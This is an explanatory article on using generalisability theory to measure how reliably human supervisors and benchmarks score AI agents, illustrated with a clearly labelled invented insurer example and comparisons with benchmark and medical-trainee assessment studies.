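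The analyst then decides whether each facet, such as the task or the supervisor, is random or fixed. As *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* explains, a facet is random if another set of conditions of the same size could have replaced those in the study. It is fixed if the study already includes every condition that matters. Supervisors are a random facet if the insurer will hire others, and fixed if the same four people will do all the scoring.

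Suppose the insurer is comparing three agents. Each drafts a letter for the same claim, and four supervisors score all three letters. (All figures about the insurer in this section are invented.)

| Agent | Priya | Tom | Lena | Omar | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.00 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Average | 3.00 | 4.00 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 3.00 |

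The analyst next calculates a mean square for each source, which measures how widely its averages are spread. The agents' averages differ from the overall average of 3 by 1, 0 and −1, and the squares add up to 2. The analyst multiplies this sum by the four scores behind each average and divides by one less than the number of agents, which gives 2 × 4 / 2, or 4.00. For the supervisors, the squares add up to 1.56, and the same steps give 1.56 × 3 / 3, or 1.56.

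Some variation is left over. Lena's scores average 0.67 below the overall average, so if nothing else mattered, she would give agent A 0.67 less than its average of 4, or 3.33. She gave it a 4, which leaves 0.67 unexplained. The squares of all 12 unexplained amounts add up to 1.33. Dividing that by 6, which is (3 − 1) × (4 − 1), gives a mean square of 0.22 for the remainder.

These mean squares include some chance variation. Even three equally good agents would get different averages from four supervisors, so part of the 4.00 comes from the remainder rather than from differences between the agents. To correct for this, the analyst subtracts the remainder's mean square, then divides the result by the number of scores in each average.

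| Source | Mean square | Calculation | Variance component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 4.000 | (4.000 − 0.222) / 4 | 0.94 |
| Supervisors | 1.556 | (1.556 − 0.222) / 3 | 0.44 |
| Remainder | 0.222 | – | 0.22 |

The final step is to compare the agents' component with the components that count as error. If the insurer only wants to rank the agents, a strict supervisor does no harm, because strictness lowers all three scores equally. The generalisability coefficient therefore leaves the supervisors' component out. For a score from one supervisor it is

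0.94 / (0.94 + 0.22) = 0.81.

If the insurer wants to know whether an agent reaches a fixed level, strictness matters, and the dependability coefficient counts it as error:

0.94 / (0.94 + 0.44 + 0.22) = 0.59.

The table of scores shows why the two coefficients differ. Priya, Tom and Lena all rank the agents A, B, C, and Omar does too, except that he ties A and B. But if the insurer accepted any agent that scored at least 3.5, it would accept A and B on Tom's scores, only A on Priya's or Lena's, and none on Omar's. With a single task, the two coefficients are the consistency and agreement versions of the intraclass correlation, with agents in place of drafts.

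Three agents are far too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval around 0.81 runs from about 0.27 to 0.99, so the calculation illustrates the method but would be a poor basis for choosing agent A.

### When every score comes from one task

A larger problem is that all three letters answered the same claim, for a cracked window. The 0.81 means that another supervisor would probably rank these three letters in a similar order, but not that agent A would write the best letter about a slow leak. With only one task, the scores would be the same whether agent A is better at everything or only at window claims.

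Test theorists call the task a hidden facet in such a study. It affects the scores, but the analysis cannot detect it because it never varied. The agents' component of 0.94 is really the sum of two components, one for general competence and one for each agent's particular talent for this task. Suppose that general competence accounts for 0.30 and talent for the task for the other 0.64. If the insurer wants to rank the agents for all its claims, the coefficient is then

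0.30 / (0.30 + 0.64 + 0.22) = 0.26.

Adding supervisors would make the mistake harder to notice. The 0.22 would average out as their number grew, and the reported coefficient would approach 1. But the correct coefficient could not exceed 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.64), or 0.32, because every supervisor would still be scoring letters about the same window.

Office scores often have hidden facets, which are conditions sampled only once. A month of scores may come from one edition of the policy, one version of the agent's instructions and one season's weather. Most commonly, each agent has attempted each claim only once.

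### The seven components

To bring the task into the open, every agent has to attempt several tasks, and every supervisor has to score all the results. The variation in scores then has seven components. Writing *a* for agent, *t* for task, *s* for supervisor and *e* for whatever else affects a score,

Var(*X*) = *V*(*a*) + *V*(*t*) + *V*(*s*) + *V*(*at*) + *V*(*as*) + *V*(*ts*) + *V*(*ats*,*e*).

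The terms with two or more letters are interactions, which are effects that appear only in particular combinations. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the same seven terms for AI models that answer test questions marked by raters. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) uses them for essays written by 30 students and scored by human and AI raters. The sizes in the table continue the insurer's example.

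| Component | What it would look like at the insurer | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Agent A's letters are better on every kind of claim, whoever scores them | 0.30 |
| Task | All the agents do well on cracked windows and badly on slow leaks | 0.50 |
| Supervisor | Lena gives lower scores than Tom to everything | 0.34 |
| Agent × task | Agent A is the best on windows and the worst on leaks | 0.64 |
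| Agent × supervisor | Priya likes agent B's chatty style and Omar does not | 0.06 |
| Task × supervisor | Omar, who once had a fire at home, is strict about fire claims only | 0.10 |
| Agent × task × supervisor, and everything else | Lena dislikes how agent C words refusals after a fire, or Tom was tired, or the agent happened to open the wrong file | 0.16 |

The one-task study had combined these components into three. Its 0.94 for agents was 0.30 + 0.64, its 0.44 for supervisors was 0.34 + 0.10, and its remainder of 0.22 was 0.06 + 0.16. It could not estimate the task's own component, because difficulty cannot vary when there is only one claim.

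When agents are ranked using one task and one supervisor, the error consists of the components that involve the agent and something else, which gives the 0.26 calculated above. When they are judged against a fixed standard, all six components other than the agent's own are error, and the dependability coefficient is 0.30 / 2.10, or 0.14. Someone with only the first study would have reported 0.59.

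A ranking loses its advantage if agent A handles windows for Tom while agent B handles leaks for Lena, because every component other than the agent's is then error for the ranking too. The ranking's coefficient also falls to 0.14. A firm can avoid this by replaying the same closed claims through each agent.

The agent's own component is whatever persists across tasks and supervisors, which is not necessarily competence. It includes any extra marks an agent earns because all the supervisors overlook the same mistakes.

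### Telling a weakness from bad luck

Suppose agent A scores 2 on a burst-pipe claim, where its general level, the ease of the claim and the supervisor's habits would predict a 4. The agent may be weak on burst pipes, or it may have made a slip it would not repeat. If each agent attempts each task only once, the three-way interaction and luck fall into the same component, and no calculation can separate them.

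The insurer can tell bad luck from a lasting weakness by running the agent on the same claim again. If four more attempts score 2, 1, 2 and 2, the agent is weak on burst pipes. If they score 4, 5, 4 and 3, the first attempt was unlucky. The spread of scores between attempts at one task measures luck. Subtracting luck's share from the spread between tasks leaves the spread due to the agent's lasting strengths and weaknesses.

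Human scoring adds another source of luck, because a supervisor may score the same letter differently on another day. In *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models*, people rated conversations with simulated patients, and their ratings differed substantially when the researchers repeated a case. GPT may have played the case differently the second time, as the people who created the conversations had noticed, or the raters may have been inconsistent. To tell these apart, the insurer needs several letters from the same agent about the same claim and several scores for the same letter. If Priya and Omar both give a new letter a 2, the letter is probably at fault, but if Priya gives it a 2 and later a 4, her scoring is inconsistent.

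Luck often accounts for most of the variation in agents' test scores. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran 432 combinations of task and agent configuration five times each. Among genuine attempts on the three tasks in its pooled analysis, about 54% of the variation in scores came from differences between runs of the same configuration. High-scoring configurations varied less. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that talk to customers by voice, scores on all nine measures varied more between repeated trials of one scenario than between different scenarios. If studies like these had run each task only once, much of this luck would have looked like a difference between tasks or agents.

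*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) also runs each task five times, and describes a single pass in five runs as "luck recorded as competence". Before calculating anything, it discards runs that failed because of the test equipment, for example when the account had run out of credit. The insurer should be more careful about what it discards, because if the policy database goes down as often in daily use as in the test, customers will experience those failures too, and they belong in the agent's record.

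### What changes with pass/fail scores

The arithmetic above assumes that luck adds about the same amount of variation to every score. Pass/fail scores break this assumption because the variation from luck depends on how good the agent is. An agent with a 90% chance of handling a claim correctly scores either 1 or 0, and the variance from that alone is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a pass. This is 0.25 for an agent that passes half the time, 0.09 at 90% and about 0.01 at 99%.

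Analysts usually model the log-odds of a pass, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), instead. On this scale, the effects of agent, task and supervisor can be added, and the randomness of a single pass or fail has a fixed variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The choice of scale can change the conclusion. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed one benchmark, SciCode, both ways. Switching from the ordinary method to the log-odds method reduced the remainder from 58% of the variation to 15% and raised the share due to task difficulty from 24% to 77%. All the models had scored below 10% on SciCode, and the ordinary method is least suitable for scores that extreme.

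A firm with a standard to meet has to convert log-odds estimates back into percentages before deciding, because the same change in log-odds can mean very different changes in the pass rate. An improvement of 0.5 raises a pass rate of 50% to 62%, but raises one of 97% only to about 98%. A reliability on the log-odds scale therefore does not carry over directly to a claim such as "fewer than 3 errors in 100".

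Pass/fail scores also distinguish some agents better than others. Stanford AIMS Lab gives a formula for the reliability of a test at a particular level of ability:

reliability = 1 − 1 / (*I* × *V*(*a*)),

where *I* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all the tasks. Suppose agents' abilities have a variance of 1 and the test has 100 equally hard tasks. For an agent that passes half of them, *I* is 25 and the reliability is 0.96. For one that passes 90%, *I* is 9 and the reliability is 0.89. At 99%, *I* is about 1 and the reliability is roughly zero. The same happens at 1%, so tasks that nearly every agent passes and tasks that nearly every agent fails are equally useless for ranking.

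Supervisors' ratings may be useful for judging whether an agent meets a fixed standard. An agent that passes 99 of 100 tasks has a pass rate known to within a point or two, which is good evidence that the rate is above 90% but hardly any evidence that the agent is better than one that passed 98.

### A large study of agent benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues applied generalisability theory to 22 agent benchmarks. Nine come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records 29,923 task attempts by 54 models using 13 scaffolds. The researchers counted a model run at two levels of reasoning effort as two models. They used the other 13 benchmarks, from the smaller Harbor Index, only to check the pooled results.

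They used the same data to estimate how reliably each benchmark ranks complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, and how reliably it ranks the models themselves, regardless of scaffold. The last column shows what the reliability for models would be if the benchmark had an unlimited number of similar tasks.

| Benchmark | Complete systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
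|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing scientific results) | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode (research programming) | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench (data analysis) | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline (customer service) | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (repairing software) | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO (competition programming) | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA (questions that require several tools) | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
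| AssistantBench (long web searches) | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online-Mind2Web (tasks on live websites) | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The two columns differ because the scaffold counts differently in each. A good scaffold is a real advantage when a firm compares complete systems, but when it compares models, an advantage that a model has in one scaffold and loses in another is error. On Online-Mind2Web, changing the scaffold could rearrange most of the ranking. The ranking's reliability across scaffolds was only 0.15 there, though the estimate was very uncertain (0.00 to 0.58), compared with 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard.

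The first column is the relevant one for an insurer that buys a complete agent and does not modify it. It stops being relevant if the vendor rebuilds the scaffold, or if the insurer picks a model from a leaderboard and has its own staff build the rest of the agent.

More tasks would not help much with the second column. For a single benchmark, the reliability of a ranking of models is

*V*(*m*) / [*V*(*m*) + *V*(*mt*)/*n*ₜ + *V*(*mc*)/*n*꜀ + *V*(*rest*)/(*n*ₜ*n*꜀)],

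where *m* is the model, *t* the task, *c* the scaffold, and *n*ₜ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds. As *n*ₜ grows, the second and fourth terms shrink to nothing, but the third does not change. It sets a ceiling, just as the single window claim did for the insurer. The largest gain from unlimited tasks was 0.097, on τ-bench Airline. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks was projected to raise the reliability of a general ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75, because a model's talent for one benchmark then matters less.

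A single result contains very little information about the model. In the pooled data, the difficulty of the task accounted for about 33% of the variation, the choice of benchmark for 26%, unexplained differences for 24%, and the model for 3%. Reliabilities for complete systems can still exceed 0.9 because hard tasks are hard for every system, so their difficulty cancels out of a ranking, and much of the remaining variation averages out over dozens or hundreds of tasks.

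An agent's absolute score depends partly on how difficult the tasks are. Dependability, the reliability of absolute scores, was lower than the reliability of the ranking on all nine benchmarks, and for several it stayed near zero however many tasks the researchers assumed. They conclude that the leaderboard has too little signal to support reliable absolute scores. A firm that approved any agent scoring above 80% on one of these benchmarks would therefore be relying on a less reliable result than the ranking.

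Some evidence suggests that the separated model component measures model ability. Hardy and colleagues used it to rank models and compared the result with rankings from four other benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.79, compared with 0.46 when models were ranked by a simple average of scores. Each comparison involved only 6 to 20 models, and the advantage was not statistically conclusive on any single benchmark.

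The high figures for complete systems also need some caution because they cover the whole range of systems on the leaderboard, including models as old as GPT-4.1. Reliability falls when candidates perform more similarly, as the two or three on a firm's shortlist probably do. The estimates for scaffolds are rough because each benchmark had only two or three, often including one built specially for it.

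The leaderboard has few repeated runs, so the study could not separate luck from the most specific interactions. Estimates of how much a model's success depends on the particular task varied widely with the statistical method. The researchers' preferred method attributed 1% to 11% of the variation within a benchmark to this interaction, while another attributed 40% to 57%. The second method has no separate residual term, so it tends to count luck as part of the interactions. An insurer that ran each agent only once per claim would have the same problem when deciding which claims not to give an agent.

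### The missing supervisors

Programs produce most of the scores in these benchmarks by running the agent's code or comparing its answer with a stored one. The analysis therefore omits the supervisor's component and its three interactions, and the reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 are not evidence about scores that people give.

Changing the scorer can change which agent ranks first. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) examined web tasks on which both experts and AI judges had scored the agents. Claude ranked first on the experts' scores, but GPT-4o ranked first on GPT-4o-mini's. A scorer who was merely stricter would have lowered both agents' scores and kept their order, so this is an interaction between agent and scorer, and adjusting for strictness would not remove it.

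No published study seems to have crossed several agents, several tasks and several human supervisors. Zhang and Esposito's study of 2,611 job interview recordings comes closest. The fortnight in which an interview took place, which captures any change in the agent over time, explained 1.4% of the variation in the combined index. Adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%, so knowing who scored a recording helped predict its score far more than knowing how the agent was performing at the time.

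For critical failures, by contrast, adding the reviewer raised the share of variation explained only from 1.6% to 2.1%. Critical failures are rare pass/fail events, and most of the variation in them is luck that neither the date nor the reviewer could explain.

The other 84% of the variation in the combined index has no clear source, because each recording had one reviewer and each interview had a different candidate and happened only once. A low score could result from a bad connection, a difficult candidate, a mistake by the agent or a hasty reviewer. The firm had only one agent, so the study has no estimate of how much scores vary between agents.

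The supervisors' share also depends on the kind of work. In *On the Dependability and Feasibility of Layperson Ratings of Divergent Thinking*, online workers with no special training scored the originality of other people's ideas. Differences between raters accounted for 26.6% of the variation in scores for new uses for an object, and 56.9% for consequences of an imaginary event. The insurer should therefore not assume that supervisors who score window claims alike will score refusal letters alike.

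A firm can find out with a small pilot. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), which concerns AI systems that label and score text, recommends varying the factors that vary in deployment. The insurer would take closed claims of several kinds, run each agent on every claim more than once, and have several supervisors score all the letters without knowing which agent wrote them. Using closed claims also ensures that no customer receives a wrong letter.

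With only one agent, the insurer could run the same pilot but could not calculate either coefficient, because there would be no variation between agents to compare with the error. It also could not distinguish claims that are hard for any agent from claims that are hard for this one. Neither limitation matters much to the directors, who want to know how often this agent errs on this work, but differences between supervisors do. In the table of seven components, the supervisor component (0.34) and the agent × supervisor interaction (0.06) both affect an agent's average when a single manager does the scoring. They add up to a variance of 0.40, or a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. If those figures held for the manager whose 400 scores averaged 4.4, a typical supervisor might well have given the same drafts an average of 3.8, and scoring another 400 would not narrow the gap.

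## Deciding how many supervisors and tasks are needed

If one manager's scores can average 4.4 where another's would average 3.8, the insurer needs more than one supervisor. It also needs enough claims to represent the variety of the agent's work, but each extra score takes staff time. A D-study uses the variance components from a G-study to calculate how precise an average score would be for any number of supervisors and tasks, so the insurer can compare plans before anyone scores a draft.

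Suppose that a larger pilot has given the insurer the following components for scores from 1 to 5. (All figures about the insurer in this section are invented.)

| Component | Size |
|---|---|
| Agent | 0.10 |
| Task | 0.30 |
| Supervisor | 0.08 |
| Agent × task | 0.25 |
| Agent × supervisor | 0.05 |
| Task × supervisor | 0.07 |
| Remainder | 0.40 |

### The formulas

An average contains less error than a single score because chance differences partly cancel out. How much each component shrinks depends on how many separate instances of it the average includes. With 20 tasks and three supervisors, the average includes 20 task effects but only three supervisor effects, even though it contains 60 scores. When *n*ₜ tasks and *n*ₛ supervisors are fully crossed, so that every supervisor scores every task, the error variance for ranking agents is

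relative error = *V*(*at*)/*n*ₜ + *V*(*as*)/*n*ₛ + *V*(*ats*,*e*)/(*n*ₜ*n*ₛ).

For judging an agent against a fixed level, hard tasks and strict supervisors also count:

absolute error = relative error + *V*(*t*)/*n*ₜ + *V*(*s*)/*n*ₛ + *V*(*ts*)/(*n*ₜ*n*ₛ).

With 20 tasks and three supervisors, the insurer gets

relative error = 0.25/20 + 0.05/3 + 0.40/60 = 0.036

absolute error = 0.036 + 0.30/20 + 0.08/3 + 0.07/60 = 0.079.

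The generalisability coefficient, which applies when ranking agents, is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.036), or 0.74. The dependability coefficient, which applies when judging an agent's level, is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.079), or 0.56. The square root of the absolute error (0.079) is the standard error of measurement, 0.28. This is the typical distance between the agent's observed average and the average it would get from all the tasks and supervisors of interest.

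Sixty scores is a lot to collect for a coefficient of 0.74. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, gets the same coefficient from six scores per person in a made-up writing test with three essays and two raters. It takes more scores to tell candidates apart when they are more alike, and differences between the insurer's agents account for 8% of the variation in single scores, compared with 39% for the writers in Brennan's example.

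### Why ten supervisors beat two hundred tasks

The obvious way to improve the study is to have the same three supervisors score more drafts. The table compares that with adding supervisors.

| Plan | Scores per agent | Ranking | Level | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 3 supervisors | 60 | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 200 tasks, 3 supervisors | 600 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.22 |
| 20 tasks, 10 supervisors | 200 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.21 |

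The third plan is slightly better than the second and takes a third of the staff time, about 17 hours per agent instead of 50 at five minutes a score. The reason is easier to see if we split the absolute error into the part that shrinks with more tasks, the part that shrinks with more supervisors, and the part that shrinks with both.

| Plan | From tasks | From supervisors | From both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
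| 20 tasks, 3 supervisors | 0.028 | 0.043 | 0.008 | 0.079 |
| 200 tasks, 3 supervisors | 0.003 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.047 |
| 20 tasks, 10 supervisors | 0.028 | 0.013 | 0.002 | 0.043 |

More than half of the error in the first plan comes from having only three supervisors, and scoring another 180 claims would not reduce that part. Even with an unlimited number of claims, three supervisors would leave a standard error of 0.21. The number of scaffolds similarly limits how reliably agent benchmarks can rank models. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, also found such a limit for AI judges. On MT-Bench, a set of test questions for chatbots, no number of questions could bring a single judge's scores to a reliability of 0.8.

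Once the insurer has ten supervisors, tasks are the largest source of error, so it should next add claims rather than more supervisors.

The usual standard error can easily hide the limit that having few supervisors puts on precision. It divides the standard deviation of the scores by the square root of the number of scores, which treats all 600 scores in the second plan as independent. This gives about 0.04 instead of 0.22, and the figure keeps shrinking as the same three people score more drafts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* found that, in two applications where AI systems did the scoring, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that accounted for the choice of judge and the wording of the instructions.

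The same mistake occurs with human raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated comparisons between two AI models, one of which had deliberately been made worse. The simulations drew on real ratings, including those for a large set of social media comments that people had rated in batches of 20. When the analysis ignored that the same people had rated a whole batch, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect the difference in accuracy, but 2,500 were necessary once it took the batches into account.

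### Giving each supervisor different claims

In the plans so far, every supervisor scores the same drafts. A G-study needs that overlap to separate the components, but once the insurer has them, it can use its supervisors' time better. Suppose that ten supervisors each score six claims, all different, so that 60 claims get one score each. The absolute error is then

[*V*(*s*) + *V*(*as*)]/10 + [*V*(*t*) + *V*(*at*) + *V*(*ts*) + *V*(*ats*,*e*)]/60 = 0.13/10 + 1.02/60 = 0.030.

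The standard error falls to 0.17, and the coefficients rise to 0.86 for ranking and 0.77 for the level. This design takes 60 scores, as many as the weakest plan in the table, but performs better than all three plans there. The agent does have to draft 60 letters instead of 20, but it can do that overnight.

The insurer must assign claims to supervisors at random, so that nobody scores only their own team's kind of claim. When the insurer compares agents, they should all attempt the same 60 claims, and the same supervisor should score every agent's letter for a given claim. Several supervisors should also score a small shared batch, because the main study cannot show whether the variance components estimated in the pilot are still accurate.

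### Certifying a single agent

With only one agent, the directors cannot calculate either coefficient, because both depend on differences between agents. Using the 0.10 from a pilot with other agents would give them a number, but it would measure how well the scores separate those agents, not whether the directors' agent is good enough.

The standard error does not have this problem. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, point out that it is in the same units as the scores and depends relatively little on which group of people took the test. It also does not require the components that a single agent leaves entangled. With one agent, the insurer cannot tell claims that are hard for any agent (0.30) from claims that are hard for this one (0.25), but it can estimate their sum, 0.55. Likewise, it can estimate the 0.13 that combines a supervisor's general strictness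 with their opinion of this agent, and the 0.47 that is left. These three sums are all that the formula needs:

standard error = √(0.55/*n*ₜ + 0.13/*n*ₛ + 0.47/(*n*ₜ*n*ₛ)).

It is also safer to estimate the sums from the agent itself than to borrow them. Lee and Harris note that the standard error usually varies with the score, so they distinguish the overall standard error from the conditional standard error for a particular test taker. An agent that is excellent on most claims and terrible on a few will have a larger standard error than one that is mediocre on all of them.

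Suppose the insurer requires an average of at least 3.5 and the agent's scores average 3.9. The firm can be reasonably confident that the agent meets the requirement if the one-sided 95% lower bound, which is the average minus 1.645 standard errors, is also above 3.5. With 20 tasks and three supervisors, the bound is 3.9 − 1.645 × 0.28, or 3.44, so the firm cannot yet be that confident. With 20 tasks and ten supervisors, the same average gives a bound of 3.56, and the agent passes.

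The multiplier of 1.645 assumes that the firm knows the variance components. If it has to estimate them from the same scores, it needs a larger multiplier, because three supervisors give a poor estimate of how much supervisors in general differ. The fourth column below allows for this using Satterthwaite's approximation. The last column shows how often an agent whose true average is 3.9 would pass if the components were known.

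| Plan | Scores | Lower bound, components known | Lower bound, components estimated | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 3 supervisors | 60 | 3.44 | 3.32 | 41% |
| 200 tasks, 3 supervisors | 600 | 3.54 | 3.31 | 58% |
| 20 tasks, 10 supervisors | 200 | 3.56 | 3.55 | 61% |
| 60 tasks, 10 supervisors, one score each | 60 | 3.62 | 3.58 | 75% |

Without an earlier pilot, 600 scores from three supervisors give no better a bound than 60 scores do. Both plans with ten supervisors still pass the threshold.

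The last column shows that a firm using the first plan will reject an agent worth 3.9 more often than it accepts it, only because the study is too small. An 80% chance of accepting such an agent requires a standard error of about 0.16, which 12 supervisors could achieve by scoring six different claims each. An agent worth exactly 3.5 would still have only a 5% chance of passing.

If a firm treats its three supervisors as fixed because nobody else will ever do the scoring, its conclusion applies only to the opinions of those three people. The 0.13 drops out of the formula, the standard error falls from 0.28 to 0.19, and the lower bound in the first plan rises to 3.59. This kind of choice can make a result look much better. In Brennan's writing test, treating the three essay topics as the only ones of interest raises the coefficient for the level from 0.68 to 0.86, although the essays and marks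 are unchanged.

Treating the tasks as fixed has the same effect. *New Report*, from the American standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on all similar questions. The second has a wider margin of error, and two models can differ clearly on the benchmark's questions without differing clearly on all similar ones. The insurer's agent will work on claims it has not seen, so the wider margin applies.

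A lower bound of 3.56 also applies only to the average score. The agent could reach it even if a few of its letters deserve a 1, and adding supervisors does not correct for an error that all of them miss. To check a limit such as 3 errors in 100, the firm has to count errors instead of averaging scores.

### How many ratings medical trainees need

Hospitals have long faced a similar decision. Senior doctors rate trainees at work, often on entrustment scales, and committees use the ratings to decide who may work with less supervision. Tessmann, Marty and colleagues (2024), in *There is no “too small” for frequent workplace-based assessment*, studied ratings that Swiss anaesthetists entered in a phone app and concluded that reaching a dependability coefficient of 0.7 takes at least 12 ratings per trainee, from four supervisors for each of three kinds of activity. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026),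 in *Assessment in competency-based medical education for anesthesiology*, cite an analysis of 67,405 records from Australia and New Zealand, which also found that 12 assessments gave a reliability of 0.70.

The Swiss figure is based on only 20 trainees. The app recorded 3,936 ratings of 295 trainees, but the variance analysis needed complete sets. Differences between the 20 trainees accounted for 21% of the variation in their ratings. Taking part was voluntary, and trainees chose which activity to have rated. The ratings had no consequences, which tends to make supervisors more candid. One of the researchers founded the company that owns the app. The median trainee collected eight ratings from three supervisors in five months, short of the recommended 12.

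A much larger study shows that the number of supervisors matters as well as the number of ratings. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency*, analysed 45,526 ratings of 466 ear, nose and throat trainees in Taiwan by 448 supervisors. Ten ratings from three supervisors gave a projected coefficient of 0.77 for ranking trainees but only 0.65 for judging their level. Reaching 0.80 for level required 30 ratings from six supervisors or 20 from eight. While 88% of trainees had at least 30 ratings, only 71% had them spread across enough supervisors, activities and settings.

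The benefit of extra supervisors depends on how much they differ. In Taiwan, supervisors' strictness accounted for 10.8% of the variation, and their differing opinions of particular trainees accounted for another 10.4%. The two together accounted for only 0.3% in a Chinese hospital where five supervisors rated 30 respiratory nurses (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Development and Clinical Validation of an Entrustable Professional Activities Framework*). On the hospital's figures, one supervisor giving 11 ratings is enough for a coefficient of 0.70, and adding supervisors helps little beyond supplying more ratings.

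He and colleagues had given all five the same training, including discussions of sample cases meant to make their scoring more consistent. They all had more than ten years' experience in respiratory care. Their training and experience may explain why they agreed, but they also worked for the same hospital and may have shared its habits, so another hospital's supervisors might have given different scores. An insurer that trains its supervisors together could get a similarly small component, but this would not prove that outsiders would agree.

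The nursing study also shows how a D-study can overstate the evidence. Its coefficient of 0.71 for the "observed protocol" assumes five supervisors giving four ratings each, but each nurse received about four ratings a week, from one supervisor at a time. With one supervisor and four ratings, the study's formula gives 0.47.

The weakest result comes from the pathology study, *Teaching and assessing intra-operative consultations in competency-based medical education*, which analysed 73 forms for 12 residents. Differences between residents accounted for only 5% of the variation, while differences between forms for the same resident accounted for 48%. With about six forms per resident, the reliability coefficient was 0.41. Reaching 0.7 would take roughly 20 forms per resident if nothing else changed.

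But the main problem was how the ratings were produced, which more forms would not have fixed. Supervisors were meant to rate the first case of the day, which was often easy, and some admitted that they did not fill in the form if the resident did badly. Some also gave high marks for steps they had not watched, to avoid being unfair. A D-study assumes that future ratings will resemble a random sample of the work, but these ratings did not.

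| Trainees | Ratings analysed | Share of variation due to the trainee | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss anaesthetists | 240, for 20 trainees | 21% | 0.7 with 12 ratings |
| Taiwanese ear, nose and throat doctors | 45,526, for 466 trainees | 27% | 0.76 with 20 ratings from 5 supervisors |
| Chinese respiratory nurses | 1,392, for 30 nurses | 18% | 0.70 with 11 ratings from 1 supervisor |
| Canadian pathologists | 73, for 12 trainees | 5% | 0.41 with about 6 forms |

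Questions on a form should not count towards these totals. The answers to the pathology form's eight scored questions had an internal consistency of 0.91, more than twice the coefficient for the residents' overall performance. Zhou and colleagues describe a study of 11,691 American anaesthesia residents in which 89% of training programmes had at least once given a resident the same score on all 25 competencies, which provides about as much information as a single score. In the same study, residents' programmes accounted for 63% to 84% of the variation between residents in their starting scores, so an insurer that compares agents rated in different offices may mostly be comparing the offices.

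The coefficients also depend on how varied the trainees were. Those in Taiwan were at every stage of a programme of four and a half years, and seniority alone would make their scores differ. With 30 ratings, the standard error of their average scores was 0.28, the same as in the insurer's first plan. Yet their coefficient for the level was 0.80 and the insurer's was 0.56, because the trainees' variance component was 0.32 and the agents' was 0.10. A firm that copied the Taiwanese target of 30 ratings to reach 0.80 would get a lower coefficient if its agents varied less than the trainees did, even with the same standard error.

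### What is different about agents

None of these numbers applies directly to agents, but the method does. Three differences between an agent and a trainee affect how a firm should use the method.

An agent's copies all have the same weaknesses. A hospital with 100 new doctors can expect one to be poor at reading scans and another at inserting tubes, so no single weakness affects every patient. But if the insurer runs 100 copies of an agent that overlooks the slow-leak exclusion, all 100 will overlook it. Scoring letters from many copies therefore does not increase the number of agents in the study, and a weakness that barely lowers the average score can affect every claim of one kind. If slow leaks make up 5% of claims, a random sample of 20 claims has a 36% chance of including none, while a sample of 60 has a 5% chance. This is another reason to have supervisors score different claims from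 one another. The firm can remove the risk of missing a kind of claim by including a set number of each.

Adding AI judges as raters has the same problem. Anand found that judges built on models from different families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family, so a panel of five judges from one family provides fewer than five independent opinions.

The second difference is that running an agent is inexpensive, so the insurer can give it any closed claim as often as it likes and show the result to anyone. A trainee treats each patient once, and no two supervisors in the Taiwanese study rated the same encounter, so Chen and colleagues could not tell how much of their largest component, the unexplained 40%, came from the trainee's performance and how much from the supervisor's judgment.

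Repeating a claim is rarely the best use of supervisors' time, however. When all the supervisors score the same draft, a chance mistake by the agent lowers all their scores, so part of the 0.25 for agent × task may be luck. Suppose luck accounts for 0.15 of that 0.25. If three supervisors score five drafts for each of 20 claims, the standard error is at best 0.26. If they score one draft for each of 100 claims, which is the same amount of work, it is 0.22. New claims reduce the error more because they average out differences between claims as well as the luck that repeats average out.

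*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* confirmed this on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as following a plan, based on a D-study, to spend the same budget first on new questions and then on different wordings. Repeats are more useful when a firm has run out of suitable tasks and the agent is erratic. NIST compared two sets of reasoning questions on which models averaged about 83%. Models were less consistent when re-answering questions about logical fallacies than questions about small tables, where more of the variation was between questions. Repeating questions would therefore reduce more of the error in the fallacy set than in the table set.

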